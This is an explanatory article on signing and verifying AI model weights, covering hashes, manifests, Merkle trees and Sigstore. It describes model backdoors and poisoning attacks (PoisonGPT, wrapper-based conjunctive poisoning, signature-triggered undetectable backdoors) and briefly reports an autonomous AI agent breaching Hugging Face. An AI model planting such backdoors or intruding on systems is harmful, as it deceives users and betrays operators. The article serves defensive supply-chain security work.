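# Cryptographic signing and provenance of AI model weights, and recovery when keys are compromised

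## What weights, hashes and signatures are

The weights of a machine-learning model are the numbers it learned in training. A large language model has billions of them. Its developer releases them in one or more files, together with smaller files that hold the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on) and sometimes code. Reading the weights does not show how the model will answer or whether somebody has changed a few of them. In an October 2023 security blog post, Google compared the problem to finding malware by reverse-engineering a compiled program, and concluded that inspecting a model is not enough to tell whether anyone has put bad behaviour into it. Cryptographic signing lets a user check who released these exact bytes, without interpreting the numbers.

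Suppose a company downloads an open model from Hugging Face, a widely used public hub for sharing models, and the model gives sensible answers. The company still needs to know whether these are the files the developer released. It can go by the name on the page, the download count and its own test questions, but researchers have documented failures of all three.

### Who handles a model before it runs

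*Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, describes a supply chain from collecting data through training and evaluation to deployment. One organisation seldom does all of this. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, and that nothing on an open hub indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its training was meant to produce.

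The trainer can alter the data, the training code and the finished weights. It can also upload a different checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training) from the one it tested.

The hub stores the copy that most users receive, so it could serve changed files to everybody or to a single customer, and an intruder in its systems might do the same. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes a breach that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026. An attacker entered through a malicious dataset, harvested cloud and cluster credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company was still investigating and had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but users had to rely on its word for this. A user who holds a developer's signature can check the file without waiting for the hub's investigation.

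Many users run a quantised version of a model instead of the developer's file. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, often four bits each, so that the model fits in less memory. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a third party usually does this. For files in GGUF, a common format for running models locally, the quantiser typically supplies its own conversion of the original weights and its own calibration statistics, along with the tokenizer, chat template and metadata. Honest quantisation therefore changes the file throughout, so a mismatch with the developer's digest is not a sign of bad intent.

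An attacker can also compromise a model without changing its weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and wrapper code that surround a model. Publishers often modify these after signing. Signing only the weights does not stop this attack, but signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs does.

The operator comes last, loading the model on its servers and answering requests. It could load different weights from the ones it advertises, perhaps those of a cheaper model, and its customers would have no file to check because they receive only text.

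### Why names, popularity and tests fall short

The classic demonstration is *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023), which changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model by the research group EleutherAI. It used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for rewriting a single factual association in a trained model. The input was a sentence pattern, the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer, Yuri Gagarin. The edited model gave that false answer when asked who first landed on the moon, and answered other questions as before.

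To show that testing would miss the change, Huynh and Hardouin ran both versions on the ToxiGen benchmark and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ToxiGen concerns toxic language and an edit about the moon landing should hardly change the score. One question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but whatever the benchmark, a tester would have to guess which fact to ask about out of everything a model can get wrong.

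To distribute the model, they created a Hugging Face account called "EleuterAI", without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to the group's real page, so the trick depended on people overlooking the missing letter. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two made the experiment public.

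A correctly spelled model name can still lead to an attacker's model. Hugging Face identifies a model by author and model name, and *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that after an author deleted its account, anyone could register the author name again. Saraf and Balassiano found several models offered for direct deployment on Google's Vertex AI whose author accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those author names and uploaded a model under the old model name, with code inside that opened a connection back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment.

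A takeover is harder to notice when the model has been transferred to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner, so a customer's code keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If the old account then disappears and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops working and the same code fetches the attacker's model without interruption.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, and most of the accounts that liked the repository had names in an auto-generated pattern. The instructions asked users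 to run a script containing a function called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`. The function instead turned off the security checks on web connections and fetched a command that led to the installation of password-stealing malware on Windows machines. A check that comes in the same package as the model provides no security, so users need to get verification software from elsewhere.

### Hash functions

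A hash function maps an input of any length to a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. For practical purposes, changing any bit of a weights file changes its digest.

Different inputs must sometimes share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests. Security rests on nobody being able to find such inputs. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute, sets out three requirements:

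- Preimage resistance: given a digest, it is infeasible to find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, it is infeasible to find another with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to find any two different inputs with the same digest.

NIST measures strength in bits, where $n$ bits mean that an attack takes on the order of $2^n$ steps. SHA-256 has 128 bits of strength against collisions and 256 against preimages. Its strength against second preimages falls slightly as files grow. It is $256 - L(M)$, where

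$$L(M) = \log_2 \frac{\text{len}(M)}{512}$$

and $\text{len}(M)$ is the length of the file in bits. A weights file of 16 gibibytes has $2^{37}$ bits, so $L(M) = 37 - 9 = 28$, which leaves 228 bits. The size of model files is thus no practical weakness.

The figures of 228 and 128 bits apply to different attackers. A hub that wants to replace a released file must find another file that matches the existing digest, which is the second-preimage problem. A dishonest developer has more freedom because it chooses both files. It could try to prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, publish the digest, let reviewers examine the harmless model and ship the harmful one later. Only collision resistance prevents this. With SHA-256, the attack would take about $2^{128}$ steps, far beyond any existing computer. The older SHA-1 offers fewer than 80 bits of collision resistance, and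 NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

A published digest from a sound hash function is therefore a commitment to one exact object, so others can detect a later substitution. For a model in many files, the developer lists each file's digest in a manifest. But the company still has to get the right digest. If it copies the digest from the page that offers the file, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too.

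### Signatures, certificates and trust anchors

A digital signature removes the need to fetch every digest over a separate trusted route. The developer generates a linked pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file $M$, it computes the digest $H(M)$ and combines it with the private key $sk$ to get a signature:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, H(M))$$

Anyone with the public key $pk$ can then check a downloaded file $M'$ by computing $\text{Verify}(pk, H(M'), \sigma)$, which returns "accept" or "reject". Without the private key, nobody should be able to make a valid signature for a new digest, even after seeing many earlier signatures. The signature covers the digest rather than the file itself, so if the hash function is broken and an attacker can produce two files with the same digest, a valid signature for one is also valid for the other.

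A public key is only a string of bits, and an attacker can generate one as easily as EleutherAI can. So the company needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the developer. One reason is a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or service. Certificate authorities (CAs) issue these certificates. Sigstore, a signing service that some model developers use, issues short-lived certificates based on a login.

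The certificate also carries a signature, which the company needs the CA's public key to check. Often that key belongs to an intermediate CA, which has its own certificate from a root CA. This creates a chain of certificates, each signed with the key that the next one certifies. The chain must end at a trust anchor, a key or certificate that the verifier already has and accepts without further proof. Web browsers and operating systems come with a list of trust anchors. A company can also do without CAs by obtaining the developer's public key directly and using it as the anchor.

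With these parts in place, the company checks its download in four steps:

1. It computes the digest of the downloaded file with its own software.
2. It follows the chain from the developer's certificate to a trust anchor it already holds. It checks the signature on each certificate, the dates of validity, and whether an issuer has revoked any of them (withdrawn trust in them).
3. It compares the name in the developer's certificate with the name it expects.
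4. It runs the verification with the certified public key, the signature and the digest from step 1, and loads the model only if the result is "accept".

Google argued that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to its signer. But if PoisonGPT's makers had obtained a valid certificate for "EleuterAI" and signed their model, steps 1, 2 and 4 would all have succeeded. Only step 3 would have caught the fraud, and only if the company verifying the model had taken the name "EleutherAI" from somewhere other than the fake page. Signatures also don't help if the real developer signs nothing, because an attacker can then omit the signature without raising suspicion.

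Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing a model during training and verifying it each time someone uses it: when it reaches a hub, when a team selects it for deployment, and when it becomes an input to another model.

### Five properties that a signature may or may not support

People often call a signed model "trusted" or "verified", and both words blur together properties that can come apart.

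| Property | The question it answers for a weights file |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Are the bytes the same as when the signer signed them? |
| Authenticity | Who vouches for them? |
| Provenance | How did they come about: from which data, code and earlier models, and in whose hands? |
| Safety | How does the model behave? |
| Confidentiality | Who can read the weights? |

Signing is relevant only to the first three. It supports integrity most directly, but only from the time the weights are hashed. Dang's *Secure Hash Standard* describes digests as a way to detect whether a message has changed since the digest was generated. So if an intruder altered the weights during training, the developer will hash and sign the altered version, and every later check will succeed.

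Provenance requires a signed record of how the model was made, in addition to a signature on the file. The developer, or the service that ran the training, has to write and sign this record. The signature shows who made the claims in the record, but those claims may be false. Liu and Tsai give the example of a quantiser who inserts a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input) and signs the result. The signature is valid and identifies the quantiser, but it doesn't show whether the file is a faithful conversion of the developer's weights.

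A signature is not evidence that a model is safe. Even a careful developer can miss a serious flaw before signing a model, and a malicious developer can sign a model it built to do harm. Knowing who signed a model does help indirectly, because a company that trusts a developer's testing can check that it has the model that developer tested.

Signing also does not hide the weights. Developers who want to keep them secret need encryption and access controls. A stolen copy still passes all four steps, because its bytes are unchanged and the signature is genuine.

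The procedure depends on the developer's private key having stayed private and on the company holding the right trust anchor. This leaves two questions. The first is what a commitment proves once its maker has fixed it, and for which versions of a model that proof still holds. The second is what users can still believe about files they have already accepted if the signing key turns out to be stolen, weak or suspect.

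## How a model is reduced to one digest

A real release is a directory, not the single file $M$ assumed in the four-step check. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face recommends weight files of about 20 GB and accepts none above 50 GB. The weights are therefore split into at least three files, or seven if the developer follows the recommendation. The directory also holds the configuration and tokenizer.

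If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid. The developer could instead sign a single archive of all the files, but would then have to re-sign and redistribute the whole archive after each small edit, as Red Hat points out. A user who needs only the tokenizer would also have to download everything to check it.

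### The OMS manifest

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) present in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, avoids both problems by signing a list of the files. Signing takes five steps:

1. The program goes through the model's directory and hashes each file.
2. It writes a manifest that gives the path and digest of every file.
3. It serialises the manifest, which means turning it into one exact string of bytes. For this it uses the format of in-toto, a framework for signed claims about software.
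4. It signs those bytes. Since a signature covers a digest, one short value now stands for the whole model.
5. It puts the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them (a public key, for example, or a chain of certificates) into a separate file called a detached bundle. The model's own files stay as they were.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program that implements this, verifies a model by checking the signature on the manifest, then hashing the files again and comparing the results with those in the manifest.

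Take a toy model of three files, each containing a single character:

| File | Content | SHA-256 digest (first 8 of 64 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 2 | d4735e3a |
| tokenizer.json | 3 | 4e074085 |
| weights.bin | 1 | 6b86b273 |

The developer signs a manifest listing these three digests. An attacker then changes the content of weights.bin from "1" to "0", which flips one bit. The file's digest is now 5feceb66, but the signed manifest lists 6b86b273, so the check fails. If the attacker also edits the manifest to match, the signed bytes change, and the first stage of verification fails instead.

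Removing a file also breaks the check. Red Hat signed IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model and verified the signature, then deleted config.json and ran the check again. The second check failed with a signature mismatch, although the weights were unchanged. However, the program by default ignores paths belonging to Git, the version-control system, so the signature does not cover files there.

Hashing the digests in a manifest together gives a single root hash for the model. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by ralphbean, a developer on GitHub, uses this root hash as the subject of every later signed claim about a model, so that the claims still refer to the right object after the model has moved from one hub or company to another.

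### Hash trees

A computer can hash several files at once, but it can't speed up the SHA-256 hash of a single 50 GB file by using more processors, because SHA-256 combines each block of input with the result from the block before it.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes this dependency. It cuts the input into blocks and hashes each one separately. It then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains, the root. For four blocks $B_1$ to $B_4$:

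$$h_i = H(B_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

The sign $\|$ means that one string follows the other. Four processors can compute $h_1$ to $h_4$ at the same time. A developer who later changes $B_3$ only has to recompute $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and $R$.

The tree also makes it possible to check one part of a model without the rest. Suppose a server has fetched only $B_3$ and already holds $R$ from a signed manifest. The supplier sends $h_4$ and $h_{12}$ along with the block. These two digests are the inclusion proof, and the server uses them as follows:

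1. It hashes the block it received to get $h_3$.
2. It computes $h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$.
3. It computes $H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$ and accepts the block if the result equals $R$.

To substitute a different block undetected, the supplier would have to find two inputs with the same digest somewhere on the path to the root, which collision resistance makes infeasible. The proof stays small because each level of the tree adds only one digest. A 140 GB model cut into 8,192-byte blocks has about 17 million blocks, but a proof for any of them needs at most 25 digests, or 800 bytes.

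Training data can also go into a tree. Sharif's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an individual proposal and not a standard, defines a training data attestation as a signed root over the hashes of all documents in a training corpus. A developer could then use an inclusion proof to show that a document belonged to the corpus without publishing the others, but could not use one to show that a document was left out.

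The root of a hash tree differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest and changes with the block size, so the signer and verifier must build the tree in the same way. Sigstore's program offers a simpler option, a manifest that lists digests of shards (pieces of a file) as well as of whole files. An early version used 1 GB shards and spread them across processors, which would split a 140 GB model into 140 independent jobs.

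### Hashing on the GPU

At an assumed 2 GB per second, hashing 140 GB takes 70 seconds. That is a short delay if it happens once, but a company that follows the advice to verify before every use repeats it each time a server loads the model. Sequential hashing can also be far slower. *Sentry* reports up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that occupies about 8.6 GB in the paper's tests. That is roughly a third of a gigabyte per second. At that rate, hashing a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes.

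Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), which has thousands of threads and is where the weights have to go anyway. Each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes. A second routine then combines neighbouring digests, halving their number at each step until only one, the root of the tree, is left.

A model's layers are scattered across GPU memory, which is the main complication in hashing them. Copying them into one continuous block is simple, but doubles the memory the model needs. Sentry can instead hash the layers where they are, using a table of their addresses, which takes only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. It can also compute a separate digest for each layer. This is usually slower, but it lets a developer who has retrained only some layers show that the others are unchanged.

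With the layers hashed in place, Sentry was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU. The largest speed-up was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. SHA-256 gained less because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for it. Its best speed-up was about 30 times on the main test machine and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

These ratios somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because the baseline hashed the model sequentially on a machine with a 64-core processor. Sharding the files across the cores would have narrowed the gap. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, is more than forty times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model. Larger models gained more from the GPU in the tests, which suggests that the advantage would persist, but nobody has shown this at the sizes where the delay matters most.

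Datasets need a different construction, because training shuffles the examples and a hash tree depends on their order. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of the individual examples by modular arithmetic. For two sets of examples $S_1$ and $S_2$ with nothing in common,

$$\text{LtHash}(S_1 \cup S_2) = \text{LtHash}(S_1) + \text{LtHash}(S_2)$$

The sum is the same whatever order the digests are added in, and removing an example only requires subtracting its digest. Sentry keeps a running sum for each data provider as batches arrive and compares it with the provider's signed value after a full pass over the data. With batches of 32 CIFAR10 images, authentication took 13% of the data-processing time, compared with 41% on the central processor. But if the sum doesn't match, the model has already trained on the tampered examples, and the developer has to discard that training.

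### What the digest must cover

Sentry's model digest covers only the weights in GPU memory. The answer a user sees also depends on the template that turns their question into the model's prompt, and on wrapper code that formats the reply and may add citations or warnings.

The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* leaves the weights unchanged and alters two text files, the wrapper and a configuration file. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and after each reply from the model, the wrapper computes a keyed hash of the marker (a hash that also takes a secret key as input) and a digest of its own text. If both match values in the configuration file, the wrapper alters the reply. In the experiments, it only inserted a harmless banner or disclaimer, or changed the order or formatting of the text. Scanners that check one file at a time have trouble finding the trigger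 because it is split across two files.

The researchers tested this on fifteen language and vision-language models, and the trigger worked every time both values matched. Benchmark scores were little help in detecting the trigger, since six of seven moved by less than two percentage points. The seventh, for image captions, recovered fully once the researchers removed the inserted text.

*Conjunctive Poisoning* also tests the common practice of partial signing, in which the developer signs the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and configuration. On the five models in the main comparison, the altered output appeared in 91 to 100% of cases without any defence and in 75 to 82% with partial signing. The signature did not cause this drop, because it does not cover the wrapper and configuration, which carry the attack. The paper attributes the drop to how outputs were rendered, parsed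 and filtered, and lists partial signing among the defences that do not block the attack.

The attack is a little contrived because the keyed hash works only if the attacker's secret key is in the victim's server settings, and it is not obvious how the key would get there. The lesson about coverage doesn't depend on this, because a simpler version with only a marker in the wrapper also changed the output, although it was easier to detect.

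Signing the whole bundle and checking all of it when the model runs stops the attack, but according to *Conjunctive Poisoning* this seldom happens on open hubs, where people treat templates as files to edit. OMS can already handle such a bundle because the manifest lists every file in the directory. Wrapper code that a company copies from a demonstration page is harder to cover, because the model's developer never had it in the directory. The company then has to assemble the files it will run, review them and sign its own manifest. Each later edit to a template needs a new signature, but only the edited file needs a new digest.

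### When the check must run

A signature check cannot cover a model that is downloaded after the check runs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can verify the signature on a software package before admitting the package to a cluster. But KServe, a model-serving platform that runs on Kubernetes, commonly downloads the model after that point, from an address whose contents may have changed in the meantime.

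The obvious remedy is to hash the model on arrival. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured what this costs. He downloaded artefacts of 2, 14 and 140 GB to a cloud machine with 32 GB of memory, and compared a plain download with two ways of computing SHA-256: during the download, or in a separate pass afterwards. The artefacts consisted almost entirely of random bytes, which is reasonable because the time depends on their size and not on what a model does with them. The median times for the two larger sizes were:

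| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, while a separate pass added 7% at 14 GB and 53% at 140 GB. The smaller artefact still fitted in memory when the second pass began, but the larger one did not, so the machine had to read it from disk again. That pass took an extra 1,186 seconds, or about 118 MB per second, which is close to the disk's limit, so nearly all of the time went on reading rather than hashing. The estimate of 70 seconds for 140 GB therefore assumes storage about 17 times as fast as this machine's.

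A slow disk also favours hashing during the download, because the processor has time to keep up. On a much faster connection, hashing could become the slowest step and lengthen the download. Kliukovkin did not measure the time needed to check the signature itself, which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

The hash is complete only when the last byte has arrived, so the server must not use the model before then. In the design Kliukovkin proposed to KServe, which was still under review when he wrote, the server does not start if the digest is wrong, the signature is missing, or the verifier crashes. A missing signature must block startup because an attacker who controls the storage can delete signatures. An old release with a valid signature would still pass these checks, so the design also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version.

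After the download, other programs in the same deployment may be able to change the verified files on disk, and if only the model server restarts, it reloads them without a new check. Sentry's method protects better against this because it hashes the copy in GPU memory, which is the one that will produce the answers. It does not cover the templates, so a careful operator would want both checks. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also allows for users who leave verification to the model hub, but they get no protection against changes between the hub and their own GPU.

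### Commitments to secret weights

In all these cases the verifier has the files. A developer that keeps its weights secret may want to prove later which model it had on a given date. It can publish a commitment now and show the weights to an inspector later. A plain digest $H(M)$ is binding, which means the developer cannot swap in a different model afterward. The commitment should also be hiding, which means the published value reveals nothing about the weights. A plain digest is not fully hiding, because anyone can test a guess against it, even though nobody can work back from it to 140 GB of unknown numbers. If a company's secret model is an unmodified open model, a competitor can hash the public files and find the match. Small files are even easier to guess, since a configuration file with a few settings may have only some thousands of plausible versions, and a program can try them all.

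The remedy is a salt, a random value $r$ that the developer generates for this one commitment and keeps secret. It publishes

$$C = H(r \,\|\, M)$$

With a 256-bit salt $r$, someone who correctly guesses the model $M$ cannot confirm the guess without also guessing $r$, which has $2^{256}$ possible values. Two commitments to the same model also look unrelated if each has its own salt. The salt must have a fixed length, because otherwise the developer could move the boundary between $r$ and $M$ and claim that the last bytes of the salt were the first bytes of the model.

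To open the commitment, the developer gives the inspector $M$ and $r$. The inspector computes $H(r \,\|\, M)$ with their own software and compares the result with the value $C$ published earlier. If the model is split across many files, the developer can commit to the digest of the manifest instead of to $M$. The inspector then hashes each file as well and compares the digests with those in the manifest.

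A hash tree lets the developer reveal only one part of the model, such as a single layer, along with an inclusion proof. One salt at the root is not enough here, because the proof contains digests of neighbouring blocks and the inspector could test guesses against them. So the developer gives each block $B_i$ its own salt $r_i$ and uses $H(r_i \,\|\, B_i)$ as the leaf.

The developer has to keep the salt and the exact bytes of the model, because it cannot open the commitment without both. A developer can also cheat without breaking any cryptography by publishing commitments to several models and later opening whichever one suits it. To prevent this, the published record has to state from the start which model each commitment stands for. When the values match, the inspector knows that these are the weights the developer committed to, but not whether the developer's servers are running them.

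## How signatures tie a model to an identity

A commitment or manifest identifies the exact bytes of a model. A signature links those bytes to a key, but users still have to link the key to a developer. OMS doesn't prescribe a method for this. Maruseac and colleagues list bare keys, self-signed certificates, certificates from an organisation's own authority, and keyless signing through Sigstore. These methods all use the same manifest and signature file format, but they differ in what users need before they can verify a signature and what an attacker has to steal to forge one.

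### Keys, certificates and logins

| Method | What the user must hold beforehand | What an attacker must steal or control |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The developer's public key | The private key |
| Certificate from an organisation's own CA | The CA's root certificate | A certified signing key, or a key of the CA |
| Keyless signing | Sigstore's root keys, the signer's identity and the name of the identity provider | The signer's login, the identity provider or Sigstore's CA |

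When a developer signs with a bare key, the signature file includes a copy of the public key, as Red Hat explains. Users can't rely on that copy, because an attacker who re-signs an altered model will include their own key. Users have to get the developer's key from somewhere else, and do so again whenever the developer changes it. A thief with the private key can sign any number of models until users stop accepting the key. Keeping the private key in a hardware device, which Sigstore's model-signing program supports, makes it harder to copy, but an intruder who can operate the device can still use it to sign files.

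With a certificate, the developer can change its signing key while users keep the same root certificate. However, a thief who gets the certificate authority's (CA's) key can certify new signing keys. For this method, the verification command in the OMS announcement takes only a root certificate, not a signer's name. If the root belonged to a public CA with thousands of customers, users would have to check the name separately. This matters less if the developer uses the root only for its own models. With a self-signed certificate, the developer vouches for itself, so users must obtain the certificate directly, as they would a bare key.

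"Keyless" signing does use a key, but the key exists only for minutes, and the signer logs in instead of keeping a long-lived secret.

### Keyless signing step by step

Sigstore's *Spec*, which sets out how client programs should behave, describes signing roughly as follows:

1. The developer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a token that states which account logged in. An automated training pipeline can get a token of its own. The identity is then, for example, one workflow file in one repository.
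2. The signing program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that names the identity and the provider. It also enters the certificate in a public log. According to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training page, the certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
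5. It sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the time.
6. It submits the signature, the certificate and a digest of the signed content to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, and gets back evidence of the entry.
7. It puts everything a verifier needs into the bundle and destroys the private key.

Users normally check the model long after the certificate has expired, so their software must first establish when the model was signed. It verifies the timestamp, then checks that the certificate chains to Fulcio's root and that every certificate in the chain was valid at the time of signing. Next, it checks that the identity and provider match the expected ones, that the log entry matches the signature, certificate and signed content, and that the signature is valid. Finally, the model-signing program hashes the model's files and compares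 the digests with those in the manifest.

The timestamp makes a private key useless to anyone who steals it a day later, unless the timestamping service backdates a signature for them. The older version of Rekor supplied the time from its own internal clock, which outsiders could not verify. In the redesigned version, announced in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, a separate service supplies the time.

### What the log proves

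Rekor keeps its entries in a hash tree and signs the root. To check an inclusion proof, the user combines the entry with a few neighbouring digests and compares the result with the signed root, as they would for a block of a model.

The log must also be append-only, so that nobody can remove an entry or alter it afterwards. A consistency proof shows that an older state of the log is still the beginning of the newer one. Suppose the log had four entries when a monitor last looked, and has since gained two:

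$$R_4 = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \qquad R_6 = H(R_4 \,\|\, h_{56})$$

The monitor saved $R_4$. The log sends it $h_{56}$ and the new signed root $R_6$, and the monitor checks that $H(R_4 \,\|\, h_{56})$ equals $R_6$. If the operator had changed one of the first four entries, the left subtree would have a different digest, and the operator would need a hash collision to make the values match. The proof needs more digests when the old size is not a power of two, but it stays short even for a very large log.

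A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to a victim and the other to everybody else, and each would pass its own consistency checks. Monitors can catch this by comparing the roots they have received. Independent witnesses can also countersign each root after checking that it extends the last one they signed, and users can then refuse any root without those signatures. Sigstore promised in its announcement to build witnessing into the redesigned Rekor.

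Neither proof shows that a signature was legitimate. If an attacker takes over a developer's login and signs a model, Rekor will record the signature like any other. The attacker can't hide the signature, because users' software will reject one that is missing from the log, but the developer has to check the log for entries it did not make.

Until recently this was impractical for some signers. *Rekor v2 Signing* describes the problem for AICR, an NVIDIA software project that signs keylessly from an automated workflow. The old log could not be searched by the identity in a keyless signing certificate, so finding AICR's entries meant reading the whole log one entry at a time. NVIDIA measured this scan running about 50 times slower than the log grew. The redesigned log lets a monitor read 256 entries at once, which makes the scan about a hundred times faster, so a single process can keep up.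 AICR had to choose the new log explicitly because Sigstore's public default still directed other programs to the old one.

### Naming the expected signer

IBM signs its Granite models keylessly and publishes a command for verifying them. The command specifies the signer with `--identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and gives the address of IBM's own login service with `--identity_provider`. Sigstore's program has no default for whom to trust during verification, because no single choice would make sense for every user.

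If a company configured its software to accept any valid signature, an attacker could download Granite, alter the weights, log in with an ordinary Google account and sign the result. Fulcio would issue a genuine certificate, Rekor would record the signature, and every cryptographic check would succeed. Moore (2021) illustrates the problem in *Santa's signatures part 1* with a Christmas card, which anyone can sign as "Santa Claus".

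Sigstore tells users to specify the identity, the identity provider and the Sigstore instance. The identity is needed because anyone can open an account with a provider like Google or GitHub, and the provider is needed because another one with weaker checks might vouch for the same email address. Users also need to specify the instance, and get the right instance's root keys from a separate source, because anyone can set up an instance whose certificate authority could issue a certificate in IBM's name.

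Users must therefore know the signer's identity before they verify a signature. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises developers to publish this identity where only trusted people can edit it. The Python Software Foundation, for example, publishes a table listing the release manager's email address and login provider for each signed release. Sigstore's page also recommends a project's README, which is poor advice for models on a hub. The README usually sits beside the weights, so an intruder who can replace the weights can also rewrite the README to name their own account. IBM's instructions are safer in this respect because they are on IBM's website.

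### From a valid signature to a trustworthy model

Trusting a model because it has a valid signature made with the right developer's key requires four further assumptions: that the developer controlled the key, that it meant to sign this file, that its build was clean, and that the model behaves well. Verification can succeed even when all four are false.

Signing systems protect control of the key more than any other assumption they rely on, but Sigstore's *Threat Model* guarantees only that somebody logged in successfully with the stated identity at the stated time, not that the person was entitled to. Somebody who hijacks an account can sign as its owner, and somebody who compromises the identity provider can sign as any of its users. An attacker who controls Fulcio can issue certificates for any identity without logging in. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for signers' accounts,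 but its login protocol provides no way to check whether an account uses it. A defender of keyless signing can reply that all these attacks leave entries in public logs. Those entries make detection possible, but only after the attacker has a valid signature, and only if somebody is monitoring the logs.

The intention to sign is harder to establish because signing is often automatic. The instructions for Sigstore's program include a loop that signs every model in a list. An attacker who controls the storage can also reuse a signature that the developer made deliberately, by serving an old release or a different model from the same signer. Kliukovkin's design therefore checks the name and version too.

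Users also need to know what the signer meant to vouch for. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, as its example of a signed model. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it shows that NVIDIA published these files in its catalogue. Users have to trust NVIDIA's handling of them to conclude that they are the files Meta released. Sigstore has suggested that hubs could sign unsigned models at upload. Such a signature would protect the files from later changes but would give no assurance about the uploader.

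A signature reveals only changes made after signing, so it can't show that the build was clean. NVIDIA, for example, signs its models just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. Quantisation adds another stage. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion and compare the result.

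Even a clean build does not guarantee that a model behaves well, and tests cannot always show whether it does. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor that others cannot detect. One of their constructions uses a digital signature scheme. The trainer adds a routine that checks each input for a hidden valid signature and changes the model's answer if one is present. With the private key, the trainer can slightly alter any input so that it carries a signature. A tester without the key, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

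An inspector who can read the weights might notice such a routine. But for certain models that learn from randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a truthful record of the data and the algorithm would not expose the backdoor.

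Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these proofs rule out a general test that could confirm that a classifier has no backdoor from its answers alone. They do not show that backdoors are usually undetectable in practice, and the stronger result does not cover large language models. The lack of such a test is a reason to find out who trained a model, and so in a way a reason to use signatures, but the user still needs grounds to think that the trainer is honest.

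### Who signs and who checks

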